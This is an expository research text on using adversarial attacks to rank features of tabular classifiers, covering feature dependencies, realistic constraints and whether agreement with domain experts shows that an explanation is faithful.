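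### A guarantee for one kind of classifier

An attacker can change a classifier's answer while keeping the attributions of the altered features low, so attributions may not reveal which features were altered. Wang and Jia (2026) prove in *EnsembleSHAP* that this deception has limits for classifiers built with the random subspace method. Such a classifier makes many copies of an input, each with all but a random subset of its features masked, classifies each copy with an ordinary base model and takes a majority vote.

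If the input has d features, EnsembleSHAP gives feature i the score

αᵢ = (1/d) × P(the base model votes for the final answer, given that the subset contains i).

The scores add up to the final answer's share of the vote. They take almost no extra time to compute because they reuse votes the classifier has already collected. If an attacker changes the final answer by altering at most T features, the guarantee gives a minimum number of altered features that must appear among the e features with the highest scores.

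The proof works because an altered feature can affect only the votes of subsets that contain it. Suppose an input has 20 features, each subset holds 4 of them, and 60% of the subsets vote "normal" and 40% vote "attack". If the "attack" votes are spread evenly, every feature starts with a score of 0.40/20 = 0.02 for that label. An attacker then alters one feature, and the majority changes to "attack".

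At least 10% of subsets must have switched, and every subset that switched contains the altered feature. Each subset's vote is divided equally among its four features, so the altered feature's score rises by at least 0.10/4 = 0.025, to at least 0.045. Any other feature appears with the altered one in only about 3.2% of subsets, so its score can rise by at most 0.032/4 = 0.008, to 0.028. The altered feature must therefore rank first.

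If one of the unaltered features had started with a score of 0.04, it could have ended at 0.048 and taken first place. Wang and Jia accordingly find that the guarantee is stronger when the original scores are evenly distributed. It is also stronger when the original vote is clear, the subsets are small relative to the input and the attacker alters few features. In practice, the bounds are estimated from a random sample of subsets, so they hold with a chosen level of confidence, which was 99% in the main tests on text.

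Wang and Jia measured the guaranteed detection rate on three sets of photographs, treating small square patches as features and reporting the top 5%. The rate averaged between 86% and 96% for an attacker who alters one patch, and between 63% and 84% for one who alters five. Each vote used only 5% of an image's patches, and accuracy on unaltered images from the three sets was 72%, 94% and 70%.

Wang and Jia tested the method on text and images, not on tables like those in the traffic and medical studies. On tables, it would need a suitable stand-in for each masked value, such as a sodium level that the base model treats as missing. It cannot certify the existing rankings in those studies, because their classifiers do not vote over random subsets of features. Even where the guarantee holds, the list may omit some altered features, including ones that switched few votes or none.

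## What if features depend on each other or the changes could not occur?

The rankings so far treat each feature as a separate quantity that can change by itself. But a table often records one quantity in several columns, which split its rank among them. Some columns are also calculated from others, and an attack that changes only one of these produces a record that could not exist.

### One quantity in several columns

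In the linear example with weights of 3, 2 and 0.5 and a score 6 above the boundary, suppose x₁ appears in the table twice. The copies are always equal and each has a weight of 1.5, so the classifier scores every real record as before. An L2 attack changes features in proportion to their weights, so it lowers each copy by 1.03 and x₂ by 1.37. Now x₂ ranks first, although a one-unit change in the duplicated quantity moves the score by 3 and a one-unit change in x₂ moves it by 2.

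Adding the changes to the two copies gives 2.06, which puts the duplicated quantity back in first place and restores the ratio of 3 to 2. This works however training divides the weight between the copies, as long as the changes keep their signs. Because the copies never differ, the data don't determine the division, and another training run might give them weights of 4 and −1. The attack would then lower one copy by 1.13, raise the other by 0.28 and lower x₂ by 0.56. The signed changes to the copies add up to −0.85, again one and a half times the change to x₂, but their absolute values add up to 1.41, which is too large.

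Summing the changes to the copies cannot correct an L1 ranking, because the L1 attack changes only x₂, which now has the largest weight, and leaves the copies unchanged. The researcher has to merge the copies before the attack by making them change together and counting that change once.

Duplicate features in real data are rarely obvious. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that some timing features in NSL-KDD are derived from others or are direct inverses of them. For example, when the share of connections to the same service rises, the share to different services falls, so a researcher has to reverse the sign of one before adding the two changes together.

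Grouping could also alter the intensive-care rankings of Sun and colleagues. Three of their 19 measurements, pH, bicarbonate and PaCO2, describe the blood's acid-base balance, and any two of them determine the third. When the attack changed the prediction from "survives" to "dies", PaCO2 and bicarbonate ranked just below sodium. Together they score 1.18 even without pH, so the group would rank well above sodium, which scores 0.64. When the attack changed the prediction from "dies" to "survives", the group would score between 1.10 and 1.64, depending on the score of PaCO2, which was outside the top six, and creatinine would stay first with 1.95.

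But a physician might add lactate to the group, because lactic acid build-up makes the blood more acidic. The group would then score between 1.82 and 2.36 and might overtake creatinine, partly because it has four members. Deciding whether lactate belongs takes medical knowledge, which correlations cannot replace. In NSL-KDD, for example, Sheatsley and colleagues found that the transport protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) correlates with most other features, but an engineer would not treat them all as one quantity.

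### Records that could not exist

Network monitors often record a connection's total bytes, number of packets and mean packet size, which is the total bytes divided by the number of packets. Suppose a connection has 5,000 bytes and 10 packets, so the mean is 500 bytes. If an attack raises the mean to 800 and leaves the other two features unchanged, no real connection could have these three values.

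Keeping each feature within its observed range, as Marino and colleagues did, does not prevent impossible combinations of values. Many real connections have 10 packets, 5,000 bytes or a mean packet size of 800 bytes, but none has all three. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that all five attacks in their larger study ignore dependencies between features. They consider this less serious for phishing, because whoever builds a phishing page controls most of its features.

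Medical records have similar dependencies. Blood with a bicarbonate level of 24 mmol/L and a PaCO2 of 40 mmHg has a pH of about 7.40. If PaCO2 rises to 50 mmHg and bicarbonate stays the same, the pH should fall to about 7.30, but a sparse attack can change PaCO2 and leave the pH at 7.40.

Enforcing a dependency can change how the features rank and the direction in which they move. Suppose a detector uses the logarithms of the three traffic features, so that log mean size equals log total bytes minus log packet count. The weights are 1 for total bytes, 1 for packet count and 2 for mean size, and the score is 0.6 above the boundary. The table shows the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary under three sets of rules.

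| Rule for mean size | Total bytes | Packet count | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes freely | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Recalculated, but not counted in the perturbation's size | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Recalculated and counted in the perturbation's size | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.17 |

In the first row, total bytes and packet count fall by the same proportion, so the mean packet size should not change, yet the attack lowers it by 18%. In the second row, the mean is calculated from the other two features. Raising log total bytes by 1 then adds 1 to the score directly and 2 through the mean, for a total of 3. Raising log packet count by 1 adds 1 directly but subtracts 2 through the mean, for a total of −1. The attack therefore raises the packet count and changes total bytes three times as much, although the two features tied in the first row. In the third row, total bytes ranks first and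 the packet count falls slightly, which keeps the change in mean size smaller. An engineer who expected the packet count to rise would be right under only one of the three rules.

### Features an adversary can set

*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in dividing traffic features into three groups. The attack changes the features that an adversary can modify, recalculates those that depend on them, and leaves all others fixed. In the example, an adversary might set total bytes and packet count, and mean size would be recalculated from them. Round-trip time depends on the network, so it would normally stay fixed. A patient's age in a medical record would also stay fixed, because nobody can change it.

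If a ranking includes both a recalculated feature and the features that determine it, it counts the same decision twice. A ranking meant to show what an adversary would choose to change should include only the features the adversary can set.

A record can also be possible but useless to the adversary. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) distinguish domain constraints, which determine what records can exist, from adversary constraints, which reflect the adversary's goal. For example, a flood must still overwhelm its target after the adversary alters the traffic. The researchers could not replay the altered traffic to check this, so they kept each feature within the range observed for the record's original class.

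According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, 33 of 53 studies limit which features can change, but only 13 also enforce both valid formats and relations between features.

### Building the rules into an attack

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid results. This can make a model look safer than it is, because a search limited to valid changes might have found an adversarial example for the same record. Another approach is to add a penalty to the attack's objective for each broken rule, as one of the attacks tested in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* does.

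*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) instead keeps the record valid at every step. It groups dependent features into families, each with one representative. The attack finds the modifiable feature with the largest gradient, changes the representative of its family and updates the other members. The rules cover ratios such as mean packet size, averages that must lie between a minimum and a maximum, and fractions that must add up to 1. Researchers have to define the families and representatives for each application, which again takes domain knowledge.

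The method changes the representative according to that feature's own gradient, which leaves out the effect the change has through the rest of the family. This weakness could affect a ranking. In the example, packet count has a weight of 1 but a net effect of −1, so if it were the representative, the attack would move it in the wrong direction.

Families can also make a ranking easier to read. Chernikova and Oprea attacked a botnet detector whose 756 features summarise the traffic on 17 ports, with one family per port. The attack changed at most three families on average, most often those for ports 443 and 80, which carry web traffic. An engineer could rank the 17 ports much more easily than the 756 features.

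The rules about which changes are possible can be wrong. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras allowed changes to only 22 features, mostly related to timing, and limited each change to 20%. Their attacks still evaded detection in up to 35.7% of cases. One of their rules requires the mean plus or minus the standard deviation to stay between the minimum and the maximum. But gaps of 1, 5, 5 and 5 milliseconds between packets have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, which add up to more than the maximum of 5. The rule therefore excludes some possible traffic, which could cause a feature to rank low.

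### JSMA with network constraints

Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) adapted JSMA, an attack that picks a few features at a time, to obey network protocols. Their version can raise or lower each feature, whichever helps the attack more. It also checks each selected feature against constraints extracted from the training data. A feature is considered compatible with a transport protocol if at least one record contains both. In NSL-KDD, which has 123 columns once each category has its own column, these constraints allow 112 columns for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP.

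If the attack picks a feature that the current protocol doesn't allow, the algorithm changes the protocol. In the paper's example, the attack switches a UDP connection from a simple file transfer service to FTP, which requires TCP. The algorithm then changes the protocol to TCP, sets every column incompatible with TCP to zero, and limits further changes to compatible columns.

The constrained attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of the records it tried against each of five networks trained on NSL-KDD. In one run, it changed about four columns per record. It fooled the network on nearly all denial-of-service attacks, probes and attempts to gain remote access, but on only 4% of the attacks in which a user gains extra privileges.

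Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that network constraints do not seem to make detectors more robust, because the attack was about as successful as on image classifiers, which have no such constraints. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the constraints, since the data and the models also differ. A better test would attack the same detectors with and without the constraints. The constraints were also weak, especially for TCP, and covered only compatibility with the protocol, so an attack could still change a mean without changing the total.

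In nearly all the adversarial examples, the attack set the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raised num_access_files, which counts operations on access control files. An engineer would probably expect both to make a connection look more suspicious, because botnets have often used IRC to receive commands and intruders may tamper with access controls. In the training data, however, both were much more common in benign traffic. Without running the attack unconstrained, we cannot tell whether the constraints helped these features reach the top of the ranking.

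The constraints did affect the counts, because Sheatsley and colleagues included the changes that the algorithm made to keep records valid. A feature can therefore rank highly because other changes required it to change, even if it had little effect on the model. Both top features are allowed only for TCP, so the algorithm has to turn a UDP flood into a TCP connection before it can change them. The resulting record satisfies the constraints but may no longer describe a flood.

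The ranking did predict what would fool the networks on new records. When the researchers applied the six most frequent changes to the half of the test data they had not used for the ranking, all five networks mislabelled every attacked record. Decision trees trained on the same data mislabelled only 16% to 50% of them, so the ranking was much less predictive for a different kind of model.

In another experiment, the attack could change only a random subset of the 41 original features. Its success rate began to fall when it could change only about 12, and was still just under 50% with five. The detector therefore had many weaknesses besides its top two features. But a real adversary's limits are not random, and may rule out changing the feature the detector depends on most, such as the number of connections in a flood.

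### The same model with and without constraints

The group's 2021 study, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from projected gradient descent and similar attacks broke domain constraints, and enforcing the constraints raised the models' accuracy under attack by up to 34%. The data again included NSL-KDD, but with only 11 features.

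Two differences may explain the conflict. In the 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues learned relations among all the features by starting with every possible rule and deleting those that any training record broke. They also repaired invalid examples after the attack, and when a repair failed, they counted the model's answer as correct. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore reflect the difficulty of repairing records. They found that projected gradient descent, which changes many features, often produced records they could not repair, so they developed an attack that changes one feature at a time. *CaFA* (2025) also suggests that changing fewer features disturbs fewer dependencies.

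Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven attacks on NSL-KDD and found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. Removing these reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. The published filter checks categories, yes-or-no features and compatibility with TCP, but not arithmetic relations, so some of the remaining examples may also be impossible. But the researchers filtered the results instead of searching again, so they may have missed valid attacks.

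Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing rankings in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They attacked a boosted-tree detector that uses two numerical features and two categorical ones (the protocol and the connection's state). Without constraints, the HopSkipJump attack changed the detector's output for 81.8% of 1,000 records. When the researchers rounded the values of whole-number features and kept only one active category per categorical feature after the attack, the figure fell to 42.9%.

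The pattern of changes also differed. The unconstrained attack altered each column for the connection's state in roughly 800 records, so the columns nearly tied, and it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. With constraints, some states changed much more often than others. For example, the column for connections that ended in a reset changed 126 times. The constraints therefore replaced a meaningless near-tie with an order that an engineer could examine, at least within this feature. Silva and colleagues do not compare full rankings of the four features, and neither do the other studies.

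Much of the fall in HopSkipJump's success rate, from 81.8% to 42.9%, happened because the researchers repaired its results afterwards. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed the classifier's answer for 89.2% of the same records while keeping the categories valid, so the fall does not mean that valid changes were half as dangerous. A ranking based on the repaired records would be misleading for the same reason.

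### Model weakness and exploitable weakness

A model has a weakness if some change to its inputs produces a wrong answer. An adversary can exploit the weakness only if they can make such a change and still achieve their aim. A ranking that allows any change can therefore reflect weaknesses that no adversary could exploit, while a ranking restricted to changes an adversary could use leaves these out.

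| Constraints on the attack | Question that the ranking answers |
|---|---|
| None | Which features could change the answer most easily if each could move freely? |
| Relations between features | Which features matter among records that could exist? |
| Those relations and the adversary's limits | Which features could this adversary exploit? |

An unconstrained ranking describes the model's worst case. It can show that a loan model depends on age, which the bank would want to know even though applicants cannot change their age. It can also show the effects of data errors, which need not follow the constraints on an adversary. For example, a software fault could miscalculate the mean packet size and leave the other columns correct. In the intensive-care study, requiring pH to match PaCO2 might exclude the recording errors that Sun and colleagues were looking for.

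The drawback is that some of these weaknesses never affect predictions on correctly recorded inputs. The classifier that weights the copies 4 and −1 gives the same answers on every real record as the one that weights them 1.5 and 1.5, but their unconstrained rankings differ. Comparing either ranking with an engineer's expectations would partly test how training happened to divide the weight between the copies.

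A constrained ranking is more useful for deciding which features to protect, but a low rank is harder to interpret because it may mean that the model does not rely on the feature, that the adversary cannot change it, or that the rules are too strict. For comparison with expert knowledge, the middle row of the table is usually the best choice. It excludes impossible records but still lets age or the length of a server's replies rank highly if the model depends on them. Researchers could then add the adversary's limits and repeat the attack on the same records. Features that drop sharply in the second ranking are weaknesses of the model that this adversary cannot easily exploit.

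## What does agreement with experts show about the model?

When an attack ranking matches what experts know, it is tempting to conclude that it explains the model correctly. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Experts know which features matter.
2. The attack ranking names the same features.
3. Therefore, the ranking explains the model correctly.

This argument is weak because it uses "matter" in two senses. Physicians know that ferritin matters for diagnosing iron deficiency, which is a fact about the disease, but the conclusion is about which features matter to one particular classifier. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the classifier relies on the same features as the experts. Researchers usually compute the ranking to find out whether that is true, so if they assume it in order to trust the ranking, they cannot then use the ranking to confirm it.

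### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that this argument treats as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would mistake it for the model's real reasons. By contrast, the ranking for the simulated chemical plant described the classifier well but barely matched the documented causes of faults.

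Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. They also reject tests based on reference answers written by people, because an explanation must account for a model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. The second objection is especially relevant to attack rankings, which describe how a model can be made to fail. A network engineer can list what a sensible detector would rely on, but an actual detector may make mistakes for reasons that are not on the list. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar warning by Camburu, who distinguishes describing how a model decides from giving the correct argument for the task.

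An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Researchers still judge explanation methods by how well they agree with people. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) propose a new attribution method and test it on a language model that predicts the outcomes of court appeals. They compare the method's scores with passages that human annotators had marked as important in each judgment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the new method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. Rawal and colleagues also suggest using explanations to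 check whether a model relies on the "correct" features when there are no labelled data to test it on. Choosing a method for this check by its agreement with people would be circular, because a method that always highlighted what people expect would get the highest score and then make every model appear to rely on the correct features. Their tests with features constructed to be predictive or unpredictive of the model's behaviour are better evidence, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

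### When agreement is evidence

Agreement with experts can support an explanation without proving it. If the experts wrote their list independently and it was unlikely to match the ranking by chance, one good explanation for a match is that the model relies on those features and the ranking has identified them.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much this reply can achieve. Suppose that, before seeing the ranking, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that it is faithful and, independently, a 60% chance that the model relies mainly on the experts' features. The experts and the attack each name 5 of 20 features, and the researcher counts at least three shared features as a match. The probability of a match is

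- 80% if the ranking is faithful and the model relies on the experts' features,
- 5% if the ranking is faithful but the model relies on other features, and
- 7.3% if the ranking is unfaithful and matches only by luck, as calculated earlier.

The probability of a match is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.073, about 0.287. The cases where the ranking is faithful contribute 0.25 to this total, so a match raises the probability that the ranking is faithful from 50% to 87%. Experts' agreement can therefore be evidence that an explanation is faithful, even though, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, experts cannot see whether it is.

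The result depends heavily on how often an unfaithful ranking would match. If the experts wrote their list after seeing the ranking, and would have found three matches 80% of the time whatever the ranking contained, a match leaves the probability that the ranking is faithful at 50%. If rankings from untrained models match 40% of the time, because of the units or the limits on the features, a match raises that probability only to 56%.

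A mismatch is harder to interpret. With the original numbers, it lowers the probability that the ranking is faithful from 50% to 35%, and the probability that the model relies on the experts' features from 60% to 47%. The ranking or the model is probably at fault, but the mismatch does not show which. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the experts are wrong.

### Four outcomes for a single feature

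The possible explanations are easier to tell apart when we consider one feature at a time. A feature can rank high on both lists, on only one, or on neither. The table gives the simplest explanation for each outcome and some alternatives. A spurious correlation is an association in the training data that results from how the data were collected and doesn't hold elsewhere.

| Ranks high on | Simplest reading | Problem in the data or model | Flaw in the attack | Gap in expert knowledge |
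|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists | The model relies on the feature for the experts' reasons | The model relies on a spurious correlation involving the same feature | Units or limits favour the feature | The experts share a bias with the people who labelled the data |
| The attack's only | The model relies on something experts would not use | The feature has a spurious correlation with the label | The attack changes features that have no effect, or changes dependent features separately | The feature has real predictive value that experts have missed |
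| The experts' only | The model does not rely on the feature | Another feature carries the same information, or the feature varied too little in training | Limits or a small budget keep the attack from changing it | The feature matters less than experts think, or only in other cases |
| Neither | The feature is irrelevant | The feature never varied in training but will in use | The feature matters only in combinations that the attack missed | Nobody has studied the feature |

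A feature that ranks high on both lists tends to get the least scrutiny, because nobody feels the need to explain it. In the intensive-care study, for example, comparing only feature names would count creatinine as a match, even though the attack changed it in an unexpected direction for one sample patient.

When a feature ranks high on the attack's list but not on the experts' list, the researcher should rule out a flaw in the attack before considering whether the model has found something the experts missed. A restoration test can show whether changing the feature had any effect. If it did, the next step is to test the model on data from another source. If a detector relies on TTL only because it has learned to recognise the laboratory's machines, its accuracy should fall on traffic from other machines, whereas a real pattern that engineers had overlooked should still work there. Testing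 on data from the original laboratory cannot distinguish these cases, because that data contains the same correlation.

If a feature appears only on the experts' list, a researcher can attack that feature alone, with wider limits, to see whether the original limits kept its rank low. If this attack has little effect, the researcher can remove a closely related feature and retrain the model. If the experts' feature then becomes important, the original model was using the related feature instead, and the experts and the model may have disagreed very little.

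A low rank on both lists is weak evidence that a feature is safe to ignore. If a feature had the same value in every training record, training doesn't determine what weight it gets, and an attack limited to the range of the training data can't change it. Experts might leave it out too, because it never varied in the data they saw. A software update could later give it new values, with unpredictable effects on the model.

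### Patterns that predict well but look meaningless

Sometimes a feature ranks high only on the attack's list, and that rank is correct even though it makes no sense to experts. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the best-known evidence for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They use "feature" for any number computed from an input, such as how furry an animal in a photograph looks. "Pattern" is clearer, since one pattern can involve many named features.

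With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a pattern f useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

A useful pattern is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of each input:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

Suppose the first average is 0.3. If perturbations can lower it by at most 0.1, the pattern is robust, because the average stays at or above 0.2. If they can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2, and the pattern indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training ignores perturbations, so it rewards both patterns equally.

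Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contain useful but non-robust patterns by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a different label, then stored the image with that label. For example, a photograph of a dog still looked like a dog but was labelled "frog". They trained a new classifier only on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

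One version assigned each wrong label at random, so the visible object gave no useful information about the label. Another used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a frog. Under that rule, a classifier that learned to recognise the visible objects would have called real dogs frogs and failed the test.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
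| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Images perturbed towards random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Images perturbed towards labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The new classifiers did much better, although only the perturbations were supposed to contain useful information connecting the images to their labels. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that attacks can exploit patterns that people cannot recognise but that predict the right answer on ordinary images. They argue that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

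### Later criticism of the experiment

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that faint robust patterns in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random labels. This explanation is less likely for the fixed-rule version, where those patterns would have to outweigh visible objects that point to the wrong class.

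In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it also generalised to the original test set. He therefore treats the experiment with adversarial perturbations as a special case of learning from a model's errors. This makes good accuracy after training on wrong labels less surprising, and weaker evidence for anything specific to adversarial perturbations.

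In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not contain useful patterns. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Under L2, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 99.3% of the time and a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. For ordinary projected gradient descent, the figures were 99.9% and 82.5%.

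He then repeated the training experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the wrong labels. After training on his special examples, a new network gave the correct label for 2.8% of the test images and the label prescribed by the rule for 70.8%. It had learned to match the visible objects to the wrong labels. With ordinary L2 attacks, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so the imperceptible patterns had more influence than the visible objects. With ordinary L-infinity attacks, they were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible objects had more influence. The original finding therefore depends on the attack as well as the data.

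In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from predictive patterns. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations neither fooled other networks nor taught a new one, which supports a link between fooling other networks and teaching a new one. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use this link to separate adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from those that don't. They feed each example to four retrained copies of the attacked network and measure how much the copies' outputs change. If the outputs barely change, the example exploits a quirk of one trained network, and they call the example an adversarial bug. Bugs were common among small perturbations, while larger ones mostly exploited predictive patterns.

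This is a problem for rankings based on the smallest perturbation, because the search may stop at a quirk of one training run before it reaches anything the model relies on more generally. Crawford and colleagues studied images, so the problem may be smaller for tables with few features. Researchers could test this by checking which adversarial examples also fool retrained models, then ranking the features separately for those that do and those that do not. If the two rankings differ, comparing a single combined ranking with expert knowledge would be misleading.

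Another objection is that these patterns may not be informative in general. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built datasets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust patterns and trained models on them in four ways. They divided each model's accuracy by the accuracy it reached with the original images. On a small version of ImageNet, ordinary training with labels gave ratios of 0.880 for robust patterns and 0.645 for non-robust ones. When a model first learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, the ratios were 0.775 and 0.074. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That is a good reason not to treat them as discoveries about the world, but a faithful explanation of a classifier trained that way would still have to include them.

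Medical images seem to have the same problem. According to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), non-robust patterns in scans look like noise to people. Maps of the important pixels were more anatomically meaningful for a model trained to resist attacks than for a non-robust one. A physician might therefore accept one model's explanation and reject the other's, even if both were faithful.

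In tabular data, a model can rely on a meaningless pattern in a feature whose name looks sensible to an expert. Suppose the tool that generated the floods in a training set always sent packets of exactly 540 bytes, while normal packets varied in size. A decision tree could learn to label a connection "attack" only if its packets were between 539.5 and 540.5 bytes. An adversarial attack could then fool the tree by changing the packet size by one byte, and ranking features by how often they were changed would put packet size first. An engineer who expected floods to use small packets would see a match, although the tree had learned only a peculiarity of the tool. Reporting the typical size of the change would have exposed this, because no theory about small packets predicts that one byte should matter.

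### Explanations that agree by design

Developers can also create agreement deliberately. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, 2026) describes earlier research showing that a classifier can be trained to predict correctly while LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it. This is possible partly because both methods usually run the model on artificial inputs. A developer could build a loan model that uses race to decide realistic applications and income to decide artificial ones, and the explanations would emphasise income.

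This trick does not transfer directly to attack rankings, because an attack starts from a real record and makes small changes. But a developer can exploit an attack that ignores dependencies between features. Suppose a table contains both monthly and annual income, which are always equal after standardisation. A linear loan model gives age a weight of 1, monthly income a weight of 10 and annual income a weight of −10. The two income terms cancel on every real application, so the model decides by age alone. But an unconstrained L2 attack changes each income feature ten times as much as age, and a loan officer who expected income to matter would approve of the ranking. If the attack has to keep the two incomes equal, changing them does not affect the model's output, so the attack changes only age.

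A dishonest developer is probably a smaller risk than a researcher who tries several norms and units and publishes the ranking that best matches expert knowledge, perhaps without meaning to mislead.

An outsider who can alter only the inputs can also make explanations misleading. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, altered inputs so that a classifier changed its answer while the explanation still highlighted a chosen part of the signal. They had full access to the classifier and the explanation method. On one artificial dataset, their attack produced the intended wrong answer in 84.8% of cases, and the explanations matched the chosen part with a score of 0.845, where 1 is perfect. Projected gradient descent, an ordinary attack, succeeded about as often (84.6%), but its explanations scored only 0.258.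 An auditor might have noticed the ordinary attack because it disrupted the explanation, but missed the dual-target attack.

The difference was much smaller on heartbeat recordings, where the explanations scored 0.713 under the new attack and 0.639 under projected gradient descent. They scored 0.636 under random noise, which produced the intended wrong answer only 9% of the time. The explanations were therefore about equally consistent whether or not the answer changed, even when nothing was done to control them. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a stable explanation is poor evidence of a reliable decision.

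Attack rankings are less vulnerable to this kind of manipulation because they combine many records and the researcher runs the attack. The main exception is a score that depends on the largest change, such as the susceptibility score in the intensive-care study, because a single altered record could distort it.

### Agreement between methods and between models

If expert opinion cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can compare explanations with each other. Munilla and Khammas check whether the top features from SHAP and LIME are also the ones that DeepFool changes. Across three datasets of traffic from connected devices and four kinds of classifier, SHAP's top features matched DeepFool's changes better than LIME's did, while LIME's top features changed less when the input was attacked. Munilla and Khammas treat a poor match as a sign that an explanation is incomplete.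 But SHAP and DeepFool measure different things, so they can both be accurate and still disagree, as the toy example showed for count.

Their test with artificial features is more informative. They add features unrelated to the task and check whether the explanations rate them as important, which LIME's did more often than SHAP's. The same test would work for attack rankings. If a column of random numbers ranks above half the real features, the lower half of the ranking means very little. The researcher would still need to check whether the model had accidentally learned to use the random column.

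In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on a much larger set of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used 873,710 ECGs, each condensed into one representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and they applied every method to all 90 networks. The networks' average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

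Different types of method gave very different results for the same network and heartbeat. Each method's results also varied between networks trained for the same diagnosis. For most methods, the average correlation between two networks' results was between 0.41 and 0.65. The lowest was 0.29, for Guided GradCAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

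These correlations do not show that the methods are unfaithful, because some of the variation may reflect real differences between the networks. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests assume models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method must explain them alike. The loan model is a counterexample, since changing its income weights from 10 and −10 to 0 and 0 would leave every real prediction the same. Arends and colleagues also acknowledge that networks can reach different but equally valid internal representations.

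Two other tests examined the link to the model more directly. When Arends and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, the results of most methods soon stopped resembling the originals, as they should. The results of SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation still somewhat resembled the originals even after every layer was random, so part of what these methods show does not come from training. The researchers also replaced the 30% of each heartbeat that a method rated most important with noisy estimates from neighbouring points. The networks' AUC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and 0.65 for the plain gradient, but only to 0.92 for GradCAM. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method and the best at finding data the networks needed, but it failed the test with random weights.

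None of the 12 methods is an adversarial attack, but the plain gradient is closely related to the smallest L2 perturbation. The gradient's results therefore suggest that an L2 attack would find inputs the network depends on, but that part of the attack's ranking could come from the network's architecture. This is another reason to compare the attack's ranking with one from an untrained network.

The ECG methods also score individual points in a signal rather than named features. Arends and colleagues point out that when a method highlights the T wave, which records the heart muscle recovering, the highlight could refer to the wave's height, shape or timing. Named features avoid some of this ambiguity, and averaging over many patients may make their ranks more stable. But if physicians agree with the rankings from only three of ten retrained networks, their agreement does not support the rankings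 from the other seven.
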